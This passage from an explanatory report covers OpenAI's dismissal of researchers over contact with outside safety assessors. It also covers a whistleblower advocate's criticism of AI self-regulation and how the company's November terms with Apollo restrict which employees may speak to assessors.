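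The letter is the researchers' own defence, so it can't settle whether OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them. Someone can break a written policy while doing what their managers seemed to want, particularly if the policy is new. Karl Koch, whose organisation supports AI whistleblowers, took the researchers' side. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), he argues that the dismissals show the danger of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves.

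The dismissals could weaken outside assessment, whatever the reasons for them. Assessors depend on employees to explain unfamiliar systems and point out records the assessors didn't know to ask for. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs without knowing exactly why may decide to say less. The researchers fear this is already happening. Their letter asks OpenAI to keep its September promise to embedded assessors and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

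OpenAI's November terms for Apollo let approved employees talk to the assessors, but contact with anyone else has to go through the company. Staff now have less reason to worry about breaking an unwritten rule, but an employee who isn't approved can no longer raise a serious concern with Apollo in confidence.
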